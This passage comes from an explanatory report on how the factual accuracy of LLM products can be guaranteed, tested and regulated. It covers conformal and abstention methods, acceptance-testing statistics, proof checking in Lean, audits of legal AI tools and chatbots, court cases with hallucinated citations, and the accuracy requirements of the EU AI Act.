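A supplier that knows the groups in advance can calibrate each one separately to give each its own guarantee. With 10 product groups and 99 examples in each, the retailer would need 990 labelled answers. Ye, Pan and Li (2026) point out in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that no method can guarantee a chosen error rate for every individual question without further assumptions. They instead guarantee averages that give extra weight to questions with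 certain features, such as difficulty.

Their guarantee also applies only to a set of answers, at least one of which is likely to be right. On school maths problems with a target of 95%, a single cut-off met the target overall but reached only 79.9% for the worst of five difficulty groups. The new method raised this to 88.5%, still below the target, and cut the average set from 4.7 answers to 2.4. A much simpler rule that returned one answer per question reached 96.4% overall and 86.5% in the worst group. Most customers would probably prefer that single answer to a slightly better guarantee that one of several answers is right.

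### Empty answers and abstention

A system could meet any target for factual accuracy by deleting every claim from its answers, so Chen and colleagues propose reporting how many answers still contain at least one claim and how many contain enough information to answer the question. Both measures would be useful in a contract.

Kotte calculates how much a system must withhold. If μ is the model's error rate and α is the target, then

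share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

Suppose a model is wrong on 24 of 100 questions and the target error rate is 10%. The formula gives the minimum share of answers to withhold as 0.14/0.9, or 15.6%. A system that withheld only wrong answers would have to withhold 15.6 of them, leaving 8.4 wrong answers among 84.4. A real detector also withholds some right answers, so the share would be higher. A better model can lower this minimum, but more calibration data cannot.

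Many of the models Kotte tested were wrong too often to certify. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, scoring method and target, the most powerful of three statistical tests certified only 80 at strict targets. These were open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so a leading commercial model might do considerably better.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives lower bounds on how often a system answers and how often those answers are right. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right, and the operator sets the cut-off so that it answers 50. If those 50 include three-quarters of the 60 it would get right, 45 of its 50 answers are right, or 90%. In practice the bound is slightly lower to allow for sample size.

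The bound treats the model's accuracy on the calibration questions as its true accuracy, so a supplier with a small calibration set would need to add a margin for error. When the system answered rather than abstained, it was right 75.0% of the time on average across six datasets. That was better than the methods Xu and colleagues compared it with, but one wrong answer in four is still too many for most warranties.

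### Acceptance testing

A buyer can also treat the whole system as a sealed box and test a random sample of its outputs, as factories do with batches of parts. If the true error rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

A system that makes no errors in n trials therefore has an error rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that it makes fewer than one error in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error. If the test plan allows one or two errors, it needs more trials:

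| Errors allowed | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

This method can be used without access to the model or a theory of how it works. It also accounts for run-to-run variation, because each trial is a random question with one random answer, as in real use. If a question produces a wrong answer in 10% of runs, those errors count in proportion to how often customers would see them.

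The trials must be independent and represent real use. Three thousand rewordings of one question would reveal little about the system's error rate on other questions. The parties must also fix the number of trials in advance and count every attempt. A system with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit, but if the supplier may repeat the test until it has made five attempts, the system's chance of passing at least once rises to 23%.

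Strict tests will fail many systems that are good enough. A system that errs on average once in 2,000 trials meets a limit of one error in 1,000, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need an error rate of about one in 28,000.

The retailer's error-rate clause, which allows 10 wrong deadlines in 1,000 enquiries, is much easier to meet. But a system that makes exactly 10 errors could have a true error rate of up to 1.7%, at the same 95% confidence. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the retailer could allow only four errors.

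An error rate measured on one version of a model may not hold after an update. A supplier that updates its model every month would need 36,000 trials a year to keep showing fewer than one error in 1,000. Checking the results at two minutes each would take 1,200 hours. The supplier can reuse old questions instead of writing new ones, but only if developers have not tuned the new version on them.

Acceptance testing is therefore practical for error-rate limits of around 1% but expensive for limits of one in 10,000 or lower. For very rare errors, a supplier needs another kind of evidence.

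### Outputs that a program can check

Some outputs have properties that a conventional program can verify completely. Lean, for example, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. This is a small theorem in Lean:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat) (ha : a % 2 = 0) (hb : b % 2 = 0) :
    (a + b) % 2 = 0 := by omega
```

The statement says that if two whole numbers are even, so is their sum. The proof comes after the symbol `:=` and here is a single instruction to run a built-in procedure, `omega`. `omega` constructs a detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

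An LLM that writes proofs may cite a theorem that does not exist, or write a different proof on every run. If the user accepts only proofs that pass the kernel, hallucination and variation do not affect the correctness of those proofs. They still affect the cost and the waiting time. If one attempt in 100 is valid, the system will need about 100 attempts on average. The system may also never find a proof, so this guarantee of correctness does not conflict with the theorems that rule out answering every question correctly.

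This guarantee applies to each output individually, and an outsider can verify it by rerunning the checker. The assessor must check that the file does not use `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or add unproved assumptions of its own. The guarantee also depends on the kernel being correct, but thousands of proofs use the same kernel, so people have strong reasons to examine it closely.

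Programmers can check code in a similar way. They write a formal specification, a precise description of what the program must do, and a verification tool checks a proof that the code always does it. The proof covers every input the specification allows, while ordinary tests try only particular inputs. For example, an LLM could write a program that calculates return deadlines, and a tool could verify it once. Customers would then get answers from the verified program, so the LLM's later behaviour would not affect those answers. The proof still assumes that the compiler and hardware work correctly.

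Data checks are simpler and much weaker. A schema lists the fields a record must contain and the values they may take. The retailer's schema might require a product code and a return period of either 30 or 60 days. Software can reject every record that breaks these rules. As with constrained output, though, a permitted value can still be wrong. In Kotte's tests, five open models that extracted data in JSON, a common format for such records, had an average error of 3.3%.

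A stronger check would look up the product in the policy table and compare the two return periods. This would check the content of the output and not just its form, but the operator would need to have the right answer in machine-readable form.

### Whether the specification says what the user meant

A checker compares the output with a formal statement that somebody has to write. Suppose a programmer asks for code to sort a list but specifies only that the result must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The programmer also needs to require that the result contain exactly the same items as the original list.

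Mathematical statements can go wrong in less obvious ways. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. A bank that wanted to prove that no payment could overdraw an account might write

balance − payment ≥ 0

With natural numbers, this is true for every balance and every payment, however large. Lean would accept a proof, but the proof would not protect against overdrafts. A theorem with contradictory conditions has the same defect, because no case can meet them and the theorem is therefore true whatever it concludes.

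Ordinary language is often ambiguous too. The retailer's policy may allow "30 days" without specifying whether they run from purchase or delivery. If the specification uses the purchase date but the retailer meant the delivery date, even a fully verified program will give customers deadlines that are too early.

An LLM that translates the user's request into a formal statement can hallucinate in the translation. It may omit a condition or change its meaning, and the checker has no access to what the user intended. Two people could write the specification independently, and a tool could then try to prove that their versions are equivalent. They could also test the specification on examples it should accept and examples it should reject. These steps find many mistakes, but two people can misunderstand the same policy in the same way.

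Checking the statement is still usually much easier than checking the output. A theorem may take a few lines to state and thousands to prove, so a reviewer can focus on the statement. The benefit is smaller when the specification is nearly as long as the program.

The retailer's supplier could use a machine check to offer a narrow per-output guarantee:

> The Assistant shall state a return deadline only if Checker 2.0 has matched it to the identified product's entry in the policy table in force on that day.

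The checker can enforce this for every reply, whatever model produced it. A customer could still receive a wrong deadline if the assistant mistook boots for headphones, or if staff had entered the wrong period in the table. The supplier can measure how often each error happens by sampling real conversations. It would also have to use sampling to measure qualities such as the clarity of a reply or the fairness of a summary, because nobody could write a complete formal specification for them.

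## Errors observed in tools in use

Customers of a finished product ask their own questions under conditions that researchers don't control, and often nobody checks the answers. Evidence about such products comes mainly from audits, in which outsiders put set questions to a product already on the market, and from records of errors that somebody happened to catch. Only an audit can produce an error rate, however many errors the records contain.

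### Legal research products sold as free of hallucinations

Legal publishers made some of the earliest strong promises about LLM products. In February 2024 an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database, said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in one of its tools. Its competitor LexisNexis promised "accurate and authoritative answers", and some marketing guaranteed "hallucination-free" citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues point out in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) that the providers published no evidence for these claims and often did not define hallucination, so customers could not know which errors the promises covered.

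The researchers wrote more than 200 legal queries by hand and registered their plan in advance so that they could not choose measures after seeing the results. They tested three legal products and, for comparison, GPT-4. They reviewed the answers themselves and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted an answer as incomplete if it did not address the query or gave correct information without citations.

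The table combines their published figures with some simple arithmetic. The last column leaves out incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, out of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 33% | about 25% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | at most about 23% | about 17% | over 60% | over 40% |

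All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4. The hallucination rate alone overstates the reliability of Ask Practical Law AI. Its rate was similar to that of Lexis+ AI, but it gave far fewer complete answers. When it did give one, it was wrong about as often as Westlaw's product.

Some of the errors would be harder to catch than others. Westlaw's product described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, which a lawyer could discover by opening the rules. Lexis+ AI applied a test for abortion laws from *Casey*, a real Supreme Court decision that the Court had overruled in 2022. A program that only checks whether cited cases exist would not have detected this error.

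Magesh and colleagues explain why retrieval is difficult in law. A passage may closely match the words of a question but come from the wrong jurisdiction or period, or state a general rule when an exception applies. Some questions have no single document that answers them.

These results refute a promise of no hallucinations, and 17% is not "nearly zero" either. They are weaker evidence of how often a practising lawyer would see an error, because the researchers designed the queries to expose weaknesses. With 200 queries, a measured rate of 17% also has a fairly wide 95% confidence interval, from about 12% to 23%.

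The rates are also out of date, since they describe products from 2024. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave 17–33% in the present tense as the rate for legal research systems with retrieval. Newer models may have improved these products considerably, but the models in HalluHard still had hallucination rates of about a third on legal questions, even with web search. HalluHard did not test the publishers' products, so its figures can't replace the old ones.

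*Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (beSpacific, 2026) reports on a comparison of vendors' past and present claims about hallucinations by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. He found that the main vendors had become a bit more cautious, but that most had overclaimed and eventually backtracked, at least implicitly. More cautious marketing is welcome, but it doesn't give customers an error rate.

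### Asking chatbots the same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading public chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, which range from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

Fact checkers marked the answers by hand on five criteria:

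- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and reflect the evidence.
- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current.
- **Consistency:** whether the answer stays materially the same from day to day and when the wording changes.
- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

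The results were mixed. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive ones. They were clearly inconsistent in only a few cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Full Fact also found that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. Quoting England's prescription charge without mentioning that prescriptions are free in Scotland would be a mistake of this kind. Users get no warning that the information is outdated or applies to only part of the country.

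Full Fact's staff had written benchmark answers, so they could identify even errors that a chatbot repeated every day. They will have to update the benchmarks whenever a policy changes.

Twenty-two questions are also too few to estimate a general error rate, however often the testers ask them. Even if the questions were a random sample from some subject and a chatbot answered all of them correctly every day, it could still be wrong about up to 13% of questions on that subject, at 95% confidence. Full Fact publishes its questions and benchmark answers, so others can check the marking, but developers can also tune their products on them.

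### Which product did the auditors test?

An auditor may not be testing the product the public uses. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* mentions an earlier trial in which models made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. If testers reach a model through a channel for developers, its supplier could object that ordinary users get a newer version, which outsiders would find hard to check.

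Two AI products can also perform differently on the same subject. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots. Many people see these summaries without choosing to use a chatbot, and Google says its version has 2.5 billion monthly users.

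An audit of news answers gave much worse results. The BBC and 22 other public media organisations, working in 18 countries and 14 languages, gave chatbots access to their content and asked about specific stories. According to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*, about 45% of the responses contained errors. Tech.co's *Study* reports that an earlier BBC study found "significant issues" in about half of answers. The two studies had different designs, so the lower figure is not good evidence of improvement.

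The NPR and BBC results are compatible because the audits tested different tasks, rejecting a well-known falsehood and accurately summarising a news story, and counted different things as errors. A supplier could truthfully advertise the NPR result while a competitor truthfully cited the BBC result against it.

### Fabricated citations in court filings

Courts provide the most detailed public record of hallucinations that people relied on. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually false citations. Charlotin normally excludes cases in which only the other side alleged this, but he includes some in which nobody confirmed that the party had used AI.

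According to the legal technology company Vaquill, the list contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. It has grown quickly from earlier totals, the first two of which come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025).

| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
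| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The pace of additions rose sharply until the winter of 2025–26 but was about the same in the last two periods. Courts may now be finding such material at a steady rate. The pace could also reflect how quickly Charlotin learns of decisions and adds them, since the date of an addition is not the date of the error.

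The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list for the United Kingdom, which includes both suspected and confirmed cases. The list grew from 76 cases on 3 September 2026 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Adding or comparing the two lists' totals would be misleading because the lists have different rules for inclusion.

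A case is also a poor unit for counting errors, because one case can contain many. The best-known entry, *Mata v. Avianca*, concerns two New York lawyers who used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim in 2023. Charlotin's entry lists 10 instances of fabricated case law, 1 of false quotation and 7 of misrepresented case law.

### What courts punish

The lawyers in *Mata* stood by the cases after their opponents and the judge questioned the citations, and submitted supposed copies of the judgments, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a false opinion. He based his decision on their failure to check the cases and their refusal to correct the record promptly, as well as on the original error.

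Lawyers' corrections can also contain errors. Techdirt's *ai hallucinations* page carries a June 2026 report that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, filed a corrected brief after fake cases were found in the original, and the corrected version contained more fake cases. A promise to correct errors therefore gives little assurance unless it also specifies an independent check of the correction.

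Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) used automated text searches to classify the outcomes of these incidents. About 28% led to warnings for lawyers, 19% to fines and 2% to dismissal of the case. Most of the 51 American fines were below $5,000, but a few exceeded $20,000.

These penalties are a poor measure of how serious the model's error was, because courts respond to how people used its output. In Western Australia in 2023, a man without a lawyer cited authorities that did not exist. The court dismissed his appeal for lack of merit and imposed no penalty. In Maine that year, another person without a lawyer cited two fabricated cases, and the court dismissed the complaint and ordered payment of the other side's costs.

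The role of AI in the Australian case is uncertain. The judges wrote only that the man might have had help from a program such as ChatGPT, and Charlotin's list marks the use of AI as "implied".

### A false authority in a prosecutor's file

A recent English case shows how long a false citation can go unnoticed. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) summarises *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, which the High Court decided on 29 October 2026. The claimant, now 14, was facing prosecution for an offence he allegedly committed at 11. His solicitors had asked the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, to review its decision to charge him.

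On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue the case. Her written record cited a nonexistent judgment, *R v J*, three times. A chief prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. On 7 October the Crown Prosecution Service sent the record to the boy's lawyers, who discovered the error. The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory", but ruled that the error had not changed the outcome.

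The false reference may have come from an AI tool, but a nonexistent citation alone does not prove that. It went unnoticed for more than five months in an organisation full of lawyers, and came to light only after the CPS gave the document to an opponent who had reason to check it. Many organisations never have to disclose their internal records, so similar errors there could easily go undetected.

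In July 2026, LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* reported that Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) lawyers had cited two fake cases in written submissions to the High Court. This was the second such embarrassment for the CPS in a few months.

### Why case counts do not give an error rate

Calculating an error rate requires the total number of court documents prepared with AI, including those without errors. Nobody has that total, and it has probably grown quickly. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

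The number of cases can therefore rise while the tools improve. Suppose people file 10,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 1% contain a false citation, and courts notice half of those, which makes 50 cases. If people file 100,000 documents the next year, the error rate falls to 0.3%, and courts still notice half, the number of cases triples to 150.

Courts and opponents also notice invented cases more easily than real cases that do not support the argument. If better search tools mainly remove invented cases, as HalluHard's results suggest, the remaining errors will be harder to spot, and the count of detected errors could fall faster than the actual number.

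eDiscovery Today considered whether better detection might explain the growth in 2025, and asked why, in that case, people had not found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a reasonable question but not a strong argument, because judges and lawyers rarely go back to check the citations in closed cases. A more watchful court would mostly find errors in new filings.

The list is also a poor basis for comparing users or products. Hicks notes that most cases involve people representing themselves. They may use AI more, be less able to check its output, or face closer scrutiny from judges and opponents. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) found that those who filed hallucinated material had most often used chatbots. This does not establish that specialist legal products are safer, because chatbots may have many more users.

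Case lists show that an error is possible and that existing checks have failed to stop it. An assessor can use them to choose which errors to test for, such as invented cases, false quotations, misdescribed judgments and errors added during correction, but would need a separate sample to find out how common each one is.

### Keeping an audit current

Repeated audits of live products come closest to what a certifier needs, because they test the whole system and count right answers as well as wrong ones. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year, which should show whether its early findings persist. But an audit can go out of date as soon as the supplier updates the product.

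An auditor could use two sets of questions in every round. The first would stay the same each time, to show which answers had changed. The second would be a fresh random sample of real enquiries, to estimate the error rate on questions the supplier could not tune the product on in advance. The auditor should use the same interface as customers and record the date and, if the supplier discloses it, the version.

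The fresh sample must be large enough to reveal a change that matters. If an update raised the retailer's rate of wrong deadlines from 2% to 4%, comparing 1,000 enquiries before the update with 1,000 after it would detect the increase about three-quarters of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 enquiries in each round, the auditor would usually miss it.

Getting access to a tool to test it can be harder than working out the statistics. Magesh and colleagues found that legal AI products had far more restrictive conditions of use than AI systems in other fields, which makes independent testing difficult. Before signing a contract, a buyer who wants regular audits should therefore negotiate the right to carry them out and share the results.

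## What regulation and technical standards demand

European Union law requires accurate output for some uses of AI, but it sets no maximum error rate, and work on the technical standard for measuring accuracy is still at an early stage.

### What Article 15 requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 15, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

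*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system can be high-risk in two ways. Its use may be listed in Annex III to the Act, which includes uses in education, law enforcement and public services. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as MRI scanners do. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market. The deployer, which uses it, must follow the instructions and monitor performance.

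Suppose a supplier sells a benefits office an LLM that condenses each claimant's file into one page for a caseworker. This system would probably be high-risk, because Annex III of the EU AI Act covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits. The supplier might invoke the Act's exemption for some listed systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, but that argument would be weak if caseworkers decided claims from the summary without opening the file. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, still requires a supplier that relies on this exemption to document its reasoning and register the system.

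Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must write technical documentation showing that the system complies. In it, the provider must list the accuracy metrics, justify them for this system, and give the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. An authority can then check the declared figures. If the provider states in the instructions that 98% of summaries contain every fact needed for the decision, an inspector can count how many do in a sample of files. Article 15 does not require every summary to be correct. The declared figure is close to an error-rate guarantee, except that the provider proposes the rate.

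### Who checks, and from when

Most providers are allowed to assess their own systems. Among the uses in Annex III, the European Union currently provides for outside assessors, called notified bodies, only for biometric systems, such as facial recognition. The benefits office could therefore receive a summariser that only its supplier had assessed. National authorities monitor systems after they reach the market and can fine providers millions of euros.

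The high-risk rules were originally due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The July regulation postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the articles that set the new deadlines:

| High-risk system | Must comply from |
|---|---|
| New system for a use in Annex III, such as assessing benefits | 2 December 2027 |
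| New system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| Any other older system | Only if its design changes significantly |

A system is "older" if it was on the market or in use before the rules began to apply to its category. A benefits office that installed a summariser in November 2027 could therefore use it for nearly three years before the accuracy rules applied.

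For LLMs, much depends on what counts as a significant change. Switching to a different model would probably count, since it could alter every summary. Whether an AI company's update to a hosted model counts is less clear if the name stays the same, and the summariser's supplier might not notice the update.

### How a standard creates a presumption of conformity

EU product laws usually state the result that a product must achieve and leave the technical details to harmonised standards. These come about as follows:

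1. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations for a standard. For the AI Act, these are mainly CEN and CENELEC.
2. National delegations draft the text, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it.
3. The Commission reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*.
4. Authorities must then presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

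According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an annex shows which clause covers which legal requirement. Standards are voluntary, so a provider may use its own method. But Bisconti and Galisai write that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of evidence. A provider that uses its own method must defend it in detail, rather than referring to one that others have already reviewed.

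The presumption that a system meets the accuracy requirement may be a poor guide to how often the system is wrong. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard to cover how to select, measure and document metrics, but to let providers decide what error rate is acceptable. A provider could then gain the presumption by following the procedure correctly, even with an error rate that another provider would consider too high.

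That standard does not yet exist, and its number has changed. Accuracy and robustness originally shared a draft, prEN 18229-2. Its comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* page of ISS, Serbia's standards institute. The European committee has apparently since split the work. StandICT.eu lists accuracy as Part 4 (prEN 18229-4) on its *AI trustworthiness framework* page and now describes Part 2 as a standard on transparency. DIN, the German standards body, registered the accuracy project and the robustness project, now Part 5, on 4 August 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* entry.

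DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, although the description below it is about transparency. Anyone who orders that draft for guidance on accuracy may get a document on transparency instead. The draft is dated January 2027, 16 months after DIN registered the project. At the same pace, a draft on accuracy would appear in December 2027, when the first high-risk rules begin to apply. The committee may be faster this time because it can reuse the earlier work.

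Providers can already obtain a presumption of conformity for their quality management by following the standard EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert records that the standard took effect on 14 October 2026, when the *Official Journal* published its reference. It was the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It supports a guarantee about the provider's process rather than a limit on errors.

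The missing standard matters most to manufacturers of some regulated products. Certain product laws let them avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. For a high-risk AI product, the Future of Life Institute's text allows this only if harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, cover all the AI requirements. Once the rules apply, these manufacturers will need outside assessment by a notified body until such a standard or specification covers accuracy.

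The way committees write the standards is also in dispute. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in their development (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Outsiders have good reason to follow this work, because even a purely procedural standard can influence which errors providers look for.

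### Four choices behind "accurate enough"

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that accuracy is not purely technical, because a provider has to choose metrics, balance them, measure them and set a threshold, and each choice affects who is harmed by errors. They cite an app for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, that was advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that a program that never reported it could score about as well. The same choices arise for the benefits office.

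A summary can be wrong in two main ways, and each needs its own metric. Precision is the share of the summary's statements that the file supports. Recall is the share of the file's decisive facts that the summary includes. Omitting a decisive fact, such as the claimant's disability, lowers recall, but the summary can still have perfect precision.

The provider must then decide how much each metric counts. A common way to combine precision (P) and recall (R) is the F-score:

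F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

A β above 1 favours recall and a β below 1 favours precision. Two invented systems show how much this matters:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 91% |
| Recall | 91% | 99% |
| F-score, β = 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| F-score, β = 2 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| F-score, β = 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

With β = 1 the systems look equally good, although A omits nine times as many decisive facts. The benefits office would probably prefer B, because a caseworker can check a doubtful statement against the file but has to read the whole file to find an omission. But a claimant could lose the benefit because of a false statement that they have large savings. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting the metrics separately, because an outsider cannot easily tell from a combined score which errors the provider considered acceptable.

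*VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that BNP Paribas uses to test LLMs against requirements that other researchers derived from the AI Act. Its headline "Trust Factor" gives a weight of 35% to resistance to cyberattacks, 25% to avoiding toxic output, and 20% each to privacy and robustness. It leaves out capability, on the grounds that a more capable model is not necessarily safer, so a model could score well and still summarise claims badly. *VERA* states that the scores are technical proxies, not legal conclusions, and that the cut-offs between bands are the bank's policy choices, but a reader who saw only the headline number could easily miss this.

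Test results depend on whose files are in the test. Suppose the office wants results for each combination of five types of benefit, four languages, and claimants with and without a disability. That makes 40 combinations, so 1,000 test files would give an average of only 25 for each, too few to rule out a high error rate. A supplier could include the right overall share of each language and of disabled claimants and still include almost no disabled claimants who wrote in Polish. Files from the same household also resemble each other, so if some were used in development and others in the test, the test would probably understate the error rate for new claimants.

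The accuracy of LLM summaries is also difficult to measure because experts may disagree about which facts in a benefits file are decisive, whereas a biopsy can settle whether a mole was malignant. The supplier would need written rules for marking the files, and different rules could produce a different accuracy figure.

Finally, the provider must set the threshold. The obvious comparison is with people, either the average caseworker or the best one. Suppose caseworkers' own notes omit a decisive fact in 4% of cases and the LLM's summaries do so in 3%. That may be good enough if the summary replaces the notes and the caseworker still reads the file, but it may not be if the caseworker reads only the summary. The provider must also decide whether the threshold applies to every group or only to the average, and whether to allow a margin for sampling error.

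Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standards, official guidelines or case law that explain what level is "appropriate". They conclude, persuasively, that uniform thresholds cannot work across such different uses. The duty still has some force. For example, a supplier that reported only an overall average would breach the documentation rules, however good that average was.

### Reproducibility without identical text

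Article 15 requires systems to "perform consistently in those respects", which refers to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. On a natural reading, an LLM can word each summary differently and still meet this requirement, as long as its level of performance stays the same. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance.

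Bisconti and Galisai define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties, which fits this reading. They propose that a laboratory first measure the system with fixed seeds and software versions, then vary the conditions as they would vary in real use and record how much the results change. The provider would supply a ready-made test environment and list the nondeterministic components. Two laboratories could then find similar error rates even if no two summaries were identical.

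This answers the objection that nobody can test a system whose output varies. It does not fully answer a claimant who asks why the summary left out a disability that another run would have included. Consider two systems that each omit a decisive fact in 2% of summaries:

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Which files are affected | The same 20 in every 1,000 | Any file, with a 2% chance on each run |
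| Overall error rate | 2% | 2% |
| Files whose result changes over five runs | None | About 96 in 1,000 |

Both systems have a stable error rate, so both could pass. System C is repeatable but always fails the same people. With System D, a claimant's result depends partly on luck, and a second run would usually correct the omission. To tell the systems apart, an assessor has to run each file several times and report how often the decisive facts change. The definition allows for this, because variation on individual files can be one of the measured properties, but a standard would have to require this measurement explicitly.

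A claimant who challenges a decision also needs to know what the caseworker saw. Bisconti and Galisai propose logging inputs, outputs and model versions, which would show this even if the system could not produce the same summary again. If an authority wanted the system to reproduce a summary exactly, the supplier would need batch-invariant software or an equivalent.

Other regulators may not accept a definition based on stable properties. The draft Annex 22 for medicines manufacturing would still exclude models with variable output from critical uses.

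### Uses outside the high-risk list

The AI Act sets a direct accuracy duty only for high-risk systems. The retailer's assistant is not on the high-risk list, so the Act does not require it to give correct return deadlines. Some other duties, such as marking AI-generated content, apply more widely, but customers cannot tell from a mark whether an answer is true.

The same general-purpose model may power both the retailer's assistant and the benefits summariser. A company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on the accuracy duty. The company will often need help from the original provider, which knows more about the system's weaknesses. Under the July amendments, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give technical access for testing.

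However, the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An AI company could therefore prohibit this change in its terms of use and leave the benefits supplier to work out the failure modes alone. Another provision requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any AI model inside it to agree in writing on the necessary information and access. A benefits supplier should settle these terms before committing to a model, while it can still choose another.

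China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not just to a list of high-risk uses. A draft from April 2023 said that generated content should be true and accurate. Read literally, this applied to every output, and no general chatbot could be sure of meeting it. The final text is much closer to a process guarantee. It requires providers to take effective measures to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content, depending on the type of service. It sets no error rate, so one false answer would not in itself show that the provider had failed to take such measures.

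### Accuracy in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, but only to information about identifiable people. It requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. A benefits summary consists almost entirely of personal data, unlike a shop's return deadline. If the summary gives the wrong income, the claimant can ask the office to correct it without waiting for the AI Act's deadlines.

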